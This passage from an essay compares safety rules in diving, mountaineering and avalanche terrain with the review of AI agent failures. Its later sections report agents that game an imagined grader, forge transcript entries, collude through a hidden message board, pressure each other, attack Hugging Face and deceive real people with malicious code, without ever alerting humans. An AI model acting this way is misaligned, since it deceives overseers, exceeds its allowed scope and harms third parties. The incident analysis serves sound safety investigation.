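The first of those figures is a little uncertain. The accepted manuscript gives 42 deaths among 1,395 descents for the earlier period, but its rows for the two routes add up to 39, which would make the rate 2.8%. Firth and colleagues had given 2.5% for the same routes and years. Whichever figure is right, the rate fell by at least two thirds.

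Dodge and colleagues offer many possible reasons, but turnaround times aren't among them. Fixed ropes now run all the way to the summit, and forecasts, oxygen equipment and clothing have improved. Commercial operators provide more Sherpa support, and rescuers can reach people higher up. Climbers may also acclimatise better, and teams may have learned not to leave stragglers behind.

Fatal falls declined the most, which suggests that the ropes were the main reason the death rate dropped. Above 8,000 metres, falls accounted for 32 of 94 deaths up to 2006 and only 4 of 60 afterwards, although more than three times as many people reached the summit in the later period. Deaths from illness, exhaustion and other causes without an injury rose from 32 to 48. Relative to the number of summits, that is a decrease of about half, much smaller than the decrease in fatal falls. A turnaround time ought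 to help most with exhaustion and illness. But the two categories overlap, because some of the climbers who fell in the earlier period were already confused or exhausted. A rope may stop such a person from falling without getting them down alive, so a death that would once have been counted as a fall is now counted as exhaustion.

The timing is also less clear than two periods suggest. Dodge and colleagues divided the record at the end of 2006 because the previous study stopped there. Huey and colleagues used five-year periods for a narrower group, climbers on their first Everest attempt:

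| Period | Climbers who summited | Died on the descent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 62 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 1995–1999 | 147 | 9 | 6.1% |
| 2000–2004 | 326 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 2005–2009 | 724 | 8 | 1.1% |
| 2010–2014 | 715 | 8 | 1.1% |
| 2015–2019 | 816 | 7 | 0.9% |

In this group the rate has hardly moved since 2000. Chance could account for much of the big drop before that, because the drop rests on nine deaths in one five-year period, which followed five years with none. The timing could still support turnaround times, since the drop came soon after the 1996 disaster, when every guide on the mountain had heard what happened to Hall and Fischer.

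Greater experience doesn't explain the improvement either. Huey and colleagues found that recent climbers were less likely than earlier ones to have attempted another Nepalese peak before Everest. Of the climbers who had, 68% reached the summit, compared with 62% of those who hadn't, but they were no less likely to die. This measure of experience is crude because it omits climbs in places like Alaska or the Andes, but the result doesn't support the idea that experienced climbers can safely do without a turnaround time.

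None of these studies can show how much of the decline is due to turnaround times. They don't compare parties that kept to a limit with parties that ignored one, and Dodge and colleagues don't report whether people have been reaching the summit earlier since 2006. Firth speculates that ropes and better teamwork helped, and says many other things the team couldn't measure could have contributed.

Climbers who reach the summit of Everest late are more likely to die on the way down. This is a good reason to set a turnaround time, probably well before 2 p.m., and to send down anyone who is falling behind before then. Measuring how many lives a turnaround time saves would require records of the time each party set, whether it turned back on time, and who survived.

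## How can a rule drawn from accidents be tested?

Accident files can suggest a rule but can't validate it, because they leave out safe outings. A warning sign found before almost every accident means little if it was just as common before safe outings, and hardly anybody writes reports on those. The missing information is *exposure*, the total number of dives, climbs or ski tours people made and the conditions they made them in.

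In an invented example, a warning sign comes before 90% of accidents and 30% of safe outings, and one outing in 50,000 ends in an accident. If everyone stayed at home whenever they saw the sign, out of 50,000 planned outings they would cancel about 15,000 safe ones and prevent 0.9 accidents. That is about 16,700 safe outings cancelled for each accident prevented.

The warning sign in this example is a good one, because outings with it are about 21 times as dangerous as outings without it. But accidents are so rare that nearly every stop under the rule is a false one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the time lost to false stops compares with the harm prevented. If an outing takes a day, the 16,700 outings given up to prevent one accident add up to about 46 years, roughly what a skier who dies at 35 loses. The rule therefore loses about as much time as it saves if the accident is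 a death, and far more than it saves if the accident is a broken leg.

An accident file can show that a sign came before 90% of accidents, but not how often it came before safe outings. If it also came before 90% of those, the sign would be worthless. Testing a rule therefore requires measuring both the share of accidents it would have prevented and the share of safe attempts it would have stopped. Uttl, McDouall and colleagues (2012), in *Avalanche Accident Risk Reduction Tools in a North American Context*, illustrate this with a parody in which a skier tosses seven coins and stays off the slope if more than four land heads. That happens 23% of the time, so the coins would prevent 23% of accidents and 23% of safe trips. According to Uttl, this matches the accident prevention of a checklist that the Canadian Avalanche Association had published for the public.

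As with trained cave divers, yearly death counts don't account for how many people are taking the risk. McCammon and McNeil (2024), in *Risk Management Trends in U.S. Backcountry Avalanche Accidents*, note that American avalanche deaths stayed roughly constant over a decade in which winter backcountry use soared. The risk per trip must have fallen, even though the count suggests no progress.

### Two ways to judge a slope

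Avalanche researchers have come closer than divers or climbers to measuring both the accidents a rule would prevent and the safe trips it would forbid. Skiers killed by avalanches away from marked runs have usually triggered the avalanche themselves, so the key decision is whether to enter a slope. Forecasters inform that decision by publishing a danger level for each region, from 1 (low) through 2 (moderate), 3 (considerable) and 4 (high) to 5 (very high).

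Werner Munter, a Swiss mountain guide, turned that level into a calculation in the 1990s. Landrø, Pfuhl and colleagues, in *Avalanche decision-making frameworks*, set out his reduction method. The skier starts with a danger potential of 2 to the power of the danger level *D*, then divides it by a factor for each precaution:

residual risk = 2^*D* / (slope factor × direction factor × group factor)

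The skier may go if the result is 1 or less. At level 3 the danger potential is 8. Choosing a slope of less than 35 degrees divides it by 4, which leaves 2, still too high. Either going in a small group or keeping off north-facing slopes, where the sun does less to settle the snow, divides it by another 2 and brings the result to 1. At level 2 the danger potential is only 4, so the gentler slope is enough by itself.

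Munter based the doubling at each level on snow stability tests and took the reduction factors from fatal Swiss accidents. He wanted to halve avalanche deaths from their 1997 level, which he estimated would make ski touring about as dangerous as hiking or driving. Unlike the thirds rule, the method lets people replace one precaution with another.

The obvious-clues method, which the American researcher Ian McCammon developed from accident records, requires only counting. The skier asks seven questions:

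- Have slab avalanches come down in the area in the last 48 hours?
- Has snow, wind or rain added significant weight in that time?
- Is this an obvious avalanche path or starting zone?
- Would gullies, trees or cliffs make an avalanche more harmful here?
- Is the danger level 3 or higher?
- Does the snow crack, sound hollow or settle with a "whumpf"?
- Has sun, rain or warm air recently melted the surface?

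The method advises normal caution for up to two clues, extra caution for three or four, and no travel for five or more. On the day after a big storm, a skier in a known avalanche path at danger level 3 already has three clues. A fresh avalanche nearby and a whumpf (the sound of the snowpack collapsing) underfoot would make five.

### Scoring the methods against accidents

In *An evaluation of rule-based decision tools for travel in avalanche terrain*, McCammon and Hägeli (2007) compared five such tools, including Munter's method, a simplified version of it, and the obvious clues method. They applied each tool to 751 American avalanche accidents and found that following its advice would have prevented between 60% and 92% of the accidents, depending on the tool.

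The share hardly varied with the party's training, its sport or the type of slab avalanche, but it did vary with climate, since four of the five aids were stricter in coastal ranges. All five did best at danger levels 3 and 4, and only the obvious clues also did well at 1 and 2. The other four aids' weakness at those lower levels affects about 20% of accidents in the United States, according to the same researchers' *Comparing Avalanche Decision Frameworks Using Accident Data from the United States* (2004). It would matter more in Switzerland, where about half of ski-touring accidents happen at those levels.

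McCammon and Hägeli knew that an aid could score well on prevention by forbidding nearly everything. They therefore also compared how much terrain each aid left open, using slope angle, and how easy it was to use. In a simulation of many users who weighed prevention, freedom and simplicity differently, the obvious clues method ranked first most often. McCammon had invented that method, which is a reason to want an independent check, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

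The measure of freedom was also rough. It counted the slopes an aid permits rather than the trips it would have cancelled, and the two differ because skiers use some slopes constantly and others almost never. McCammon and Hägeli were also among the designers of the Canadian checklist. *The Avaluator* (Haegeli, McCammon and colleagues, 2006) explains that the designers would have liked to give users a risk, but exposure data were too hard to collect. They used the share of past accidents prevented instead, and warned that it can't predict whether a slope will avalanche. By their count, 90% of past accidents had happened on slopes with three or more clues and 47% on slopes with five or more.

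Uttl and colleagues think even these figures are much too high. Accident reports often don't mention whether a clue was present, and the researchers had dropped the incomplete reports. In a 2005 report on the same 751 accidents, McCammon and Hägeli had as few as 115 accidents left for one of the aids and 252 for the obvious clues. When Uttl's team coded over 1,000 accidents and treated an unmentioned clue as absent, only 14% had five or more clues, a figure at which the checklist does worse than the coins.

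Assuming a clue was absent because the accident record doesn't mention it is a strong assumption. Uttl and colleagues defend it for the obvious clues, which an investigator would probably notice and record, but a rescuer digging someone out may not record that the snow sounded hollow. The true figure could lie anywhere between 14% and 47%. Records of agent failures have gaps too, so anyone scoring a rule against them will have to decide how to treat missing entries.

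The aids also disagreed with one another. Uttl's team found a correlation of only 0.14 between the go or no-go advice from the obvious clues and from Munter's beginner version, which uses only danger level and slope angle. After filling in missing slope angles at random, the team found that the beginner version would have prevented 75% of the accidents. But it would also have kept Canadian skiers out of avalanche terrain for most of the winter. In 2010 the Canadian Avalanche Centre replaced its checklist with one that added the slope's steepness and shape and any persistent weak layer in the snow.

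### Adding the tours that ended safely

Swiss researchers found their exposure data on hikers' and skiers' websites, where people post GPS recordings of their tours. Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk taken*, collected 7,355 ski tours from 14 winters and placed a point every ten metres along each track. They kept the 2.1 million points in terrain where an avalanche was possible, and matched each to the previous evening's forecast. Then they did the same for 784 avalanche accidents. Dividing accidents by points gave the relative risk of different conditions:

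| Danger level | Accidents | GPS points | Risk compared with level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | 29 | 532,022 | 1 |
| 2, moderate | 353 | 1,183,560 | 5.5 |
| 3, considerable | 401 | 421,033 | 17.5 |
| 4, high | 1 | 1,056 | 17.4 |

Accident counts alone understate how much riskier level 3 was than level 2. Level 3 had only slightly more accidents, but skiers covered nearly three times as much ground at level 2, so the risk at level 3 was about three times as high. Over the first three levels, risk rose about fourfold with each step, whereas Munter had assumed it doubled.

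The direction a slope faces mattered less than accident counts alone would indicate. North-facing slopes had 3.6 times as many accidents as south-west-facing ones, but skiers also preferred them, so the risk was only 2.1 times as high. Munter's method lets skiers divide their risk by 3 if they avoid the northern half of the compass, but in the Swiss data that half was only 1.7 times as dangerous as the southern half. Altitude, however, mattered more than the existing methods allowed for.

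With both halves of the data, researchers could also score the methods properly. Degraeuwe, Schmudlach and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Avalanche Risk Assessment for Backcountry Ski Tours*, begin with a deliberately silly rule, to go out only at danger level 1. It would prevent about 95% of accidents, but only about a quarter of tours take place at that level. They then tested four serious methods on 1,250 accidents and 8,558 tours. The graphical method is a Swiss chart of danger level against slope angle. The quantitative method and SLABS are statistical models built from accidents and GPS tracks together. These are the results in avalanche terrain:

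| Method | Strict limit: accidents avoided | Strict limit: safe travel given up | Looser limit: accidents avoided | Looser limit: safe travel given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munter's reduction method | 85% | 41% | 44% | 9% |
| Graphical method | 87% | 29% | 63% | 11% |
| Quantitative method | 84% | 26% | 63% | 10% |
| SLABS | 83% | 20% | 62% | 9% |

Munter set the looser limit, and Degraeuwe and colleagues added a stricter one for comparison. He had hoped to halve deaths, so avoiding 44% of accidents comes close. But SLABS avoids 62% while ruling out the same amount of safe travel. It uses slope angle, altitude, direction and danger level, which is much the same information that Munter had. Most of the gain comes from weighting that information correctly, which nobody could do without data on safe tours.

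Again, the people running the comparison had built the winning method, SLABS, and they tested it on the same records they had used to build it. This probably inflates its results only slightly, because SLABS has just four inputs and there is a lot of data. Its greater drawback is that nobody can calculate it in their head on a mountain. It runs on a website that rates tours in advance.

The results also depend on which safe travel is counted. If the researchers include harmless flat ground, the graphical method's strict limit rules out 13% of safe travel instead of 29%. In the same way, a stopping rule for agents could seem to block almost no safe runs if the count included thousands of trivial ones that it would never have stopped.

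GPS tracks have their own gaps. They come from people who choose to share their tours, and they leave out slopes that skiers rejected because they looked bad, so the measured risk is what remains after people have used their judgement. Winkler and colleagues found that behaviour changed only a little with conditions, but they couldn't say how much this affected their results. Plans would be a poor substitute for tracks because, according to the University of Zurich's *Tracking the slopes*, people click on riskier tours online than they go on to make.

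More data of this kind may not settle the risk at level 4. Hardly anyone tours at that level, so the estimate rests on a single accident, and the true risk could be anywhere from 2 to 127 times that at level 1. If everyone obeys a warning, nobody can tell from ordinary records whether it was right. An agent's harness can log safe runs as easily as failed ones, but once it enforces a limit, its logs no longer show what happens beyond that limit.

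### An experiment with a checklist

An experiment avoids this problem by giving a rule to some people and not to others. Such experiments are rare in dangerous sports, but the epidemiologist Shabbar Ranapurwala ran one in the summer of 2012, reported in *Prevention of Scuba Diving Mishaps Using a Predive Checklist* (2014). He tested a written list of checks to make before a recreational dive. DAN had drawn up the list with instructors and diving doctors and tried it out on 16 divers. The list is a short set of instructions meant to prevent known kinds of accident, though it isn't a stopping rule like the thirds rule.

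The trial covered 2,041 dives at four sites in North Carolina, Mexico and the Cayman Islands. Divers on one boat share the same sea conditions and can read each other's checklists, so Ranapurwala randomised whole days at a site instead of individual divers. On 40 of these days, 617 divers received the checklist before diving and a log to fill in afterwards. On the other 30 days, 426 divers received only the log. At the end of the day, everyone answered a questionnaire about what had gone wrong.

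Divers given the checklist reported 32% fewer mishaps overall, with 36% fewer major ones, such as surfacing too fast or running low on air, and 26% fewer minor ones, such as a flooded mask. These figures compare all divers on checklist days with all divers on other days, including the 30% of the checklist group who didn't use the list as intended.

Ranapurwala estimates that the checklist led to one fewer mishap in every 26 dives. That figure is consistent with major mishaps, which occurred 11.2 times per 100 dives without the checklist. For all mishaps, which occurred 29.4 times per 100 dives, a 32% reduction would mean one fewer in about every 11 dives.

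Randomising matters because comparing divers who choose to use a checklist with those who don't can exaggerate its effect. In *Mishaps and unsafe conditions in recreational scuba diving and pre-dive checklist use* (2017), Ranapurwala, Wing and colleagues compared divers in the trial's control group by their own checklist habits. Those who routinely used a written checklist had 69% fewer major mishaps than the rest, nearly twice the reduction found in the trial. Some of the gap between the two results may come from trial divers who ignored the checklist they were given, but people who bring their own are probably careful in other ways too. The 69% figure also rests on only 33 written-checklist users, who had three major mishaps in 59 dives. Divers who relied on a memorised checklist did no better than those who used none.

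The trial has two main weaknesses. Divers reported their own mishaps and knew whether they had used the checklist, and a mishap may not cause an injury. The 247 mishaps in the control group caused none. Researchers have to count mishaps because deaths are so rare. Ranapurwala and colleagues cite an estimate of just over 16 deaths a year per 100,000 divers. A trial with a good chance of detecting a one-third drop from that rate would have to follow roughly 700,000 divers in each group for a year. Agents are much easier to experiment on, since a developer can run the same tasks thousands of times on a test system, with and without a rule, and let the runs without it fail.

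### When a simple rule beats judgement

The 30% who didn't follow the checklist may have been careless, or they may have been experienced divers who had already checked everything on it. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, reviewed the research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and found two opposing views of rules and the people who break them. In one, experts or managers write rules in advance as fixed limits on what workers may do, and a violation is bad behaviour to eliminate. In the other, rules are patterns that skilled people work out on the job, and competence largely means knowing how to adapt them to the situation.

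On the first view, Rob Hall broke his rule on Everest when he kept climbing after two o'clock. On the second, he was an expert adjusting the rule to a day that still looked good. Each view explains something the other misses, and Hale and Borys try to combine them by making monitoring and revision central to how rules are managed.

Beginners have the most to gain from a fixed rule, because they don't yet have any patterns to adapt. Haegeli and colleagues designed the Canadian card on this principle and expected people to rely on it less as they gained experience. Experts use much more information than a card can hold. Landrø and colleagues surveyed 100 avalanche experts, and 81 of them used more than 33 factors in their decisions, while whole frameworks include between 11 and 31. Munter, by contrast, meant his method partly as a check on conclusions that experts had reached by other means.

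He had a good reason: skiers are slow to learn about avalanches from experience. *Risikomanagement da capo* (Reuter, 2020) puts the chance of triggering one at a dangerous spot at around 1 in 1,000, even at danger level 3. A skier can ignore the warnings for years and conclude that they are exaggerated. Judgement improves through feedback, and here nearly all of it is misleading. Someone who pools data from thousands of tours can learn things that no single skier could learn from their own.

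McCammon and Hägeli's aids would have prevented about the same share of accidents among trained parties as among untrained ones. We can't conclude from this that training doesn't help, because the data cover only accidents and leave out the times trained parties recognised the danger and went home.

A simple rule is therefore most useful when failures are rare but serious, stopping unnecessarily does little harm, and a few visible signs account for most of the danger. Judgement works better when the important facts are local. Degraeuwe and colleagues expect skiers to adjust the SLABS rating for conditions the model can't take into account, such as fresh cracks in the snow, which make a slope more dangerous than its rating, or many existing tracks, which suggest it is safer. They call combining the rating with this kind of judgement "still a big challenge".

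Studying what people do in practice can also improve a rule. Swiss forecasts name the altitudes and slope directions where the danger is greatest, and skiers commonly treated everywhere else as one danger level lower. The GPS tracks showed that this was about right in most places but too lenient on high slopes that faced partly outside the named directions. Winkler and colleagues therefore proposed tightening the rule on high slopes, by allowing the one-level reduction only if they lie completely outside those directions, and relaxing it on any slope more than 400 metres below the named altitude, by allowing a two-level reduction. Accident reports alone could not have justified either change.

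## What can reviewers learn from the records of agent failures?

People who investigate deaths in caves or on mountains work from bodies, gauges and the memories of survivors. An AI agent can leave a much fuller record, because its harness can store all the text that went into the model and every action that came out. An investigator can often read what the agent wrote just before it went wrong. The difficulty is getting those records and using them before the model is retired.

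### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues describe three kinds of record. Activity logs contain the instructions, web pages and tool results that the model received, along with its written reasoning and its actions. System documents explain how the developers built the agent and what they changed in each version. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and any errors it returned.

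Suppose the agent that is moving customer records between databases leaves 3,000 of them behind, after the new database has returned an error. The logs may show that the harness cut the error message off, in which case the model never had a chance to react. If the message did arrive, Ezell and colleagues distinguish four ways the agent could have failed:

- It overlooked the message (observation).
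- It took the error for a harmless warning (understanding).
- It recognised the problem and carried on anyway (decision-making).
- It tried to copy the records again and got the command wrong (action execution).

These labels describe behaviour and don't imply that the agent has a mind like a person's. They are useful because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A stopping rule might help an agent that receives an error and carries on, but it won't help one that never receives the error.

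A model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it arrived at an action, even though it is the evidence reviewers are most tempted to rely on. Investigators have a similar problem with people. The survivors at Cenote Calimba, for example, couldn't explain their wrong turn.

Without a company's own records, an investigator can explain only part of a failure. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software around the model had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as someone else's and followed them anyway.

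### What 487 public records can show

Most investigators can work only from published accounts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records from 2022 to September 2026, gathered from databases, security advisories, court records and news reports, with duplicates merged. Most aren't accidents. In 285 of them, researchers reported or demonstrated a weakness, and only five of those involved harm to a real person or organisation. Another 110 are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild. The other 92 are failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of those did real harm.

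The 92 failures without an attacker are the closest match to a cave diver's death, but fewer than half of them involve the kind of AI agents that companies now give long tasks. The registry's tables imply that 44 concern physical machines that don't use generative AI. Only 38 concern generative systems that took the harmful action themselves, and 34 of those caused real harm. By comparison, Buzzacott and colleagues coded 368 deaths.

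Even so, the registry reveals a gap in how people test agents. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests, and found that every test depends on an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's output, so none covers an agent that runs a destructive command when no attacker is involved.

Kumar and colleagues do not calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many runs the 487 records came from. The number of records also depends on who publishes. A single security researcher's website is the largest source, and companies rarely announce that a safeguard worked. The share of records that involve real harm depends on the sources too. Among generative systems that acted themselves, it is 24%, but it rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are left out.

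The same problem explains the registry's most striking pattern. The share of records with real harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, which looks like strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Separating the records by how they became public gives a different picture:

| How much the system did by itself | Real harm, all records | Real harm, attacks and failures in use | Real harm, weaknesses reported or demonstrated |
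|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needed approval for important actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, at least three quarters of the attacks and failures in use did harm, while reported weaknesses rarely did. The overall share of records involving harm rises with autonomy because 92% of the records for assistants are reported weaknesses, compared with 44% for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted every level to the mix of records in the whole registry, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Autonomy may still be dangerous, but showing that would require counting the runs at each level.

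The registry has other weaknesses. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so, unlike for the cave-diving deaths, there is no measure of how often two people would agree independently. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. The worst gap for anyone writing stopping rules is that too few sources report whether anyone could undo the damage or how much authority the agent had.

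### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been running them on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program using one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve that way.

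METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began to communicate. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which all installed software from the same internal store. Some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, noticed traces of the others there. On 8 July one agent left a request for help in the store, and others answered. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

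Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts, the step-by-step records of their runs, to check how they had got the flag. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected, and their search for clues about how it worked led to the attack on Hugging Face.

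Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They read transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning and interviewed OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. It also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it made some drafting decisions.

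The reviewers began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, they could trace only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, some of which were already in the first set. With these, the reviewers could match 99 of 100 random messages to a likely author. Reviewers of other incidents could run the same check with little effort.

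The fuller set also showed that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had made the record show a command or result that wasn't genuine. Every case the reviewers found was a small, obvious trial meant to fool an imagined grader rather than people, but they couldn't rule out subtler forgeries.

Some of the agents' experiments were likely to end the run of any agent that tried them, so agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. When one agent tried to put off its experiment for two hours, another told it that it had already spoiled its own chance of passing and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent apparently went ahead. Unlike a diver who is low on gas, who has every reason to be careful, an agent near the end of its budget may have little to lose, so a spending cap could make the last part of a run riskier.

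More than 90% of the agents that were already active on the board joined the attack, and many of them wrote that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent described the attack as malicious activity and stayed out. METR does not explain why this agent declined when hundreds like it joined, and a single refusal is too little evidence for a rule.

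No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others reasoned that they had nobody to tell, though they didn't look for a way to reach anyone. A few reported problems on the message board instead.

The reviewers couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, as many ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model overlooked data, invented differences between sets of transcripts and tended to favor the agent it was reading about. METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the reviewers on purpose.

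The review left several questions open. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the reviewers don't know why, or whether those agents would have gone on to cheat successfully. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced this behaviour. The reviewers also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They saw only agents that had used the board, so they couldn't compare those agents with the many thousands that hadn't. Avalanche researchers had the same problem before they collected GPS tracks of safe tours.

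### Running the failure again

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had run seven models on simulated computer networks 122 times. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

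AISI counted all its runs, so reviewers can calculate rates, which they can't do from the registry. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Several of the nine may therefore stem from a single failure.

*Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical account of the worst case. An agent searched the internet for words related to its task and found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the test. It proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code, then invented people to vouch for the change. A member of the public warned that the code was malware, and a human maintainer rejected the change. The episode lasted about a day and a half. AISI found out when its security staff noticed unusual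 traffic, and it shut down every run within an hour.

The framework from Ezell and colleagues fits this case well. The agent made an error of understanding when it mistook a stranger's project for part of the test. Open internet access and missing filters made that error dangerous. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules, much like the broken tasks at OpenAI. But the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the violations.

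AISI couldn't tell from the logs whether the agent knew that the people it was deceiving were real. A reviewer of a diving death would have to leave such a question open, because nobody can rerun the Calimba dive with the arrow at the junction removed. Researchers can do something close to that with an agent. All of a model's information about a run is in the text the harness sends it, so they can return it to a recorded step, change one fact and let it continue. The model's choices vary between attempts, so they would have to run the original and changed versions many times and compare how often each goes wrong.

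In the AISI case, researchers could tell the model, at a step before the attack, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. If attacks then became rarer, the agent had probably taken the maintainer for a character in a test. If they didn't, a warning in the instructions about real people would probably not be enough to stop this behaviour.

Either result would leave some doubt. A model that kept attacking might have treated the warning as part of the fiction. A model that stopped might have done so only because the warning made the scenario look like a test, and the improvement might then not carry over to real work.

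### Failures that never reach a file

A diver's death in a cave usually becomes public, but a company can find an agent's failure in its own logs and tell nobody. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to publish what they find. The AI Incident Database (2026) entry on the AISI case rests on four published reports, including AISI's own, and might not exist if AISI had not disclosed the case.

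Companies that want to disclose their failures may have trouble finding them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three incidents, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic counts four in its later assessment. To check for more, it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged, and Claude found nothing else as serious.

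Near misses go unrecorded even more easily. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely used system for doing so.

OpenAI had a near miss shortly before the Hugging Face attack. In late June its agents were already leaving each other messages in the software store, and one had gained administrator access to it. On 4 July their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, dealt with the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which also erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were messaging each other again.

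Laws now require companies to report some failures. Sidhu and colleagues compare two of the main ones:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a model) or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases where a model deceives its developer |
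| Normal deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European definition covers only harm that has already happened, so a near miss doesn't count. California's definition, which New York's RAISE Act has adopted, includes one kind of event that may precede any harm, in which a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

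Most ordinary agent failures don't meet these definitions. If the migration agent loses a company's customer records, California's law probably doesn't apply, and the European law would apply only if the loss counted as serious harm to property. The malicious code that AISI's agent tried to insert did no known harm, so it wouldn't meet the European definition. Companies therefore have no general duty to report the small failures and near misses that reviewers could learn from with the least harm done.

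The reports that do come in may not explain much. Under the European Commission's template, the initial report covers little about causes beyond what went wrong and the likely reason, and the root cause comes in a final report. Such reports usually list dates, systems, causes and effects. Without the number of runs that ended safely, regulators would have the same trouble calculating rates as Kumar and colleagues.

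### How quickly agent records age

Records of agent failures lose their value much faster than records of diving deaths, partly because companies delete them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detects a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can spend a user's money.

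Full logs can also outlast the model that produced them. Replaying a failure requires the same model version in a similar environment, and OpenAI had locked its main model away within weeks of the attack. Locking a model away is sometimes justified, but it removes the best way to find out why a failure happened. Ezell and colleagues propose secure programmes that give investigators access to the model after a serious incident.

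Findings about one model's behaviour go out of date soonest. The rate of 9 in 43 runs is for Mythos 5 with its filters switched off, and a successor with different training might do better or worse. Findings about an agent's surroundings should last longer. The two July incidents involved models from two companies in tests run by two organisations, but in both, some agents had tasks that were impossible or appeared to be, the agents could reach the internet, and they found places to leave messages for each other.

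AISI's changes after the incident mostly concern those surroundings. It is adding checks that the intended route to a solution works, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Even after Mythos 5 is gone, a reviewer could test controls like these against the July logs by working out which of the 19 actions each one would have blocked, and how much legitimate work it would have blocked in the other 112 runs.

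## How much of its budget should an agent hold in reserve?

An agent should reserve enough of its budget to clean up after itself wherever it stops, plus a margin for surprises. That is seldom exactly the third that cave divers reserve. Their figure comes from a calculation about two people sharing gas, and the same calculation gives an agent a different answer for each kind of task.

### Where the third comes from

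Two divers with equal tanks and equal breathing rates swim into a cave, and each uses a share *f* of a tank on the way in. At the farthest point, one of them loses all their gas. Both must now get out on what the other has left, which is 1 − *f*. If the way out takes *r* times as much gas as the way in, each diver needs *rf*, so they both get out only if

2*rf* ≤ 1 − *f*, which means *f* ≤ 1/(1 + 2*r*).

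| Gas for the way out, compared with the way in (*r*) | Most a diver can use going in | Turn point from 200 bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40% | 120 bar |
| 1 | 33% | 133 bar |
| 1.5 | 25% | 150 bar |
| 2.5 | 17% | 167 bar |

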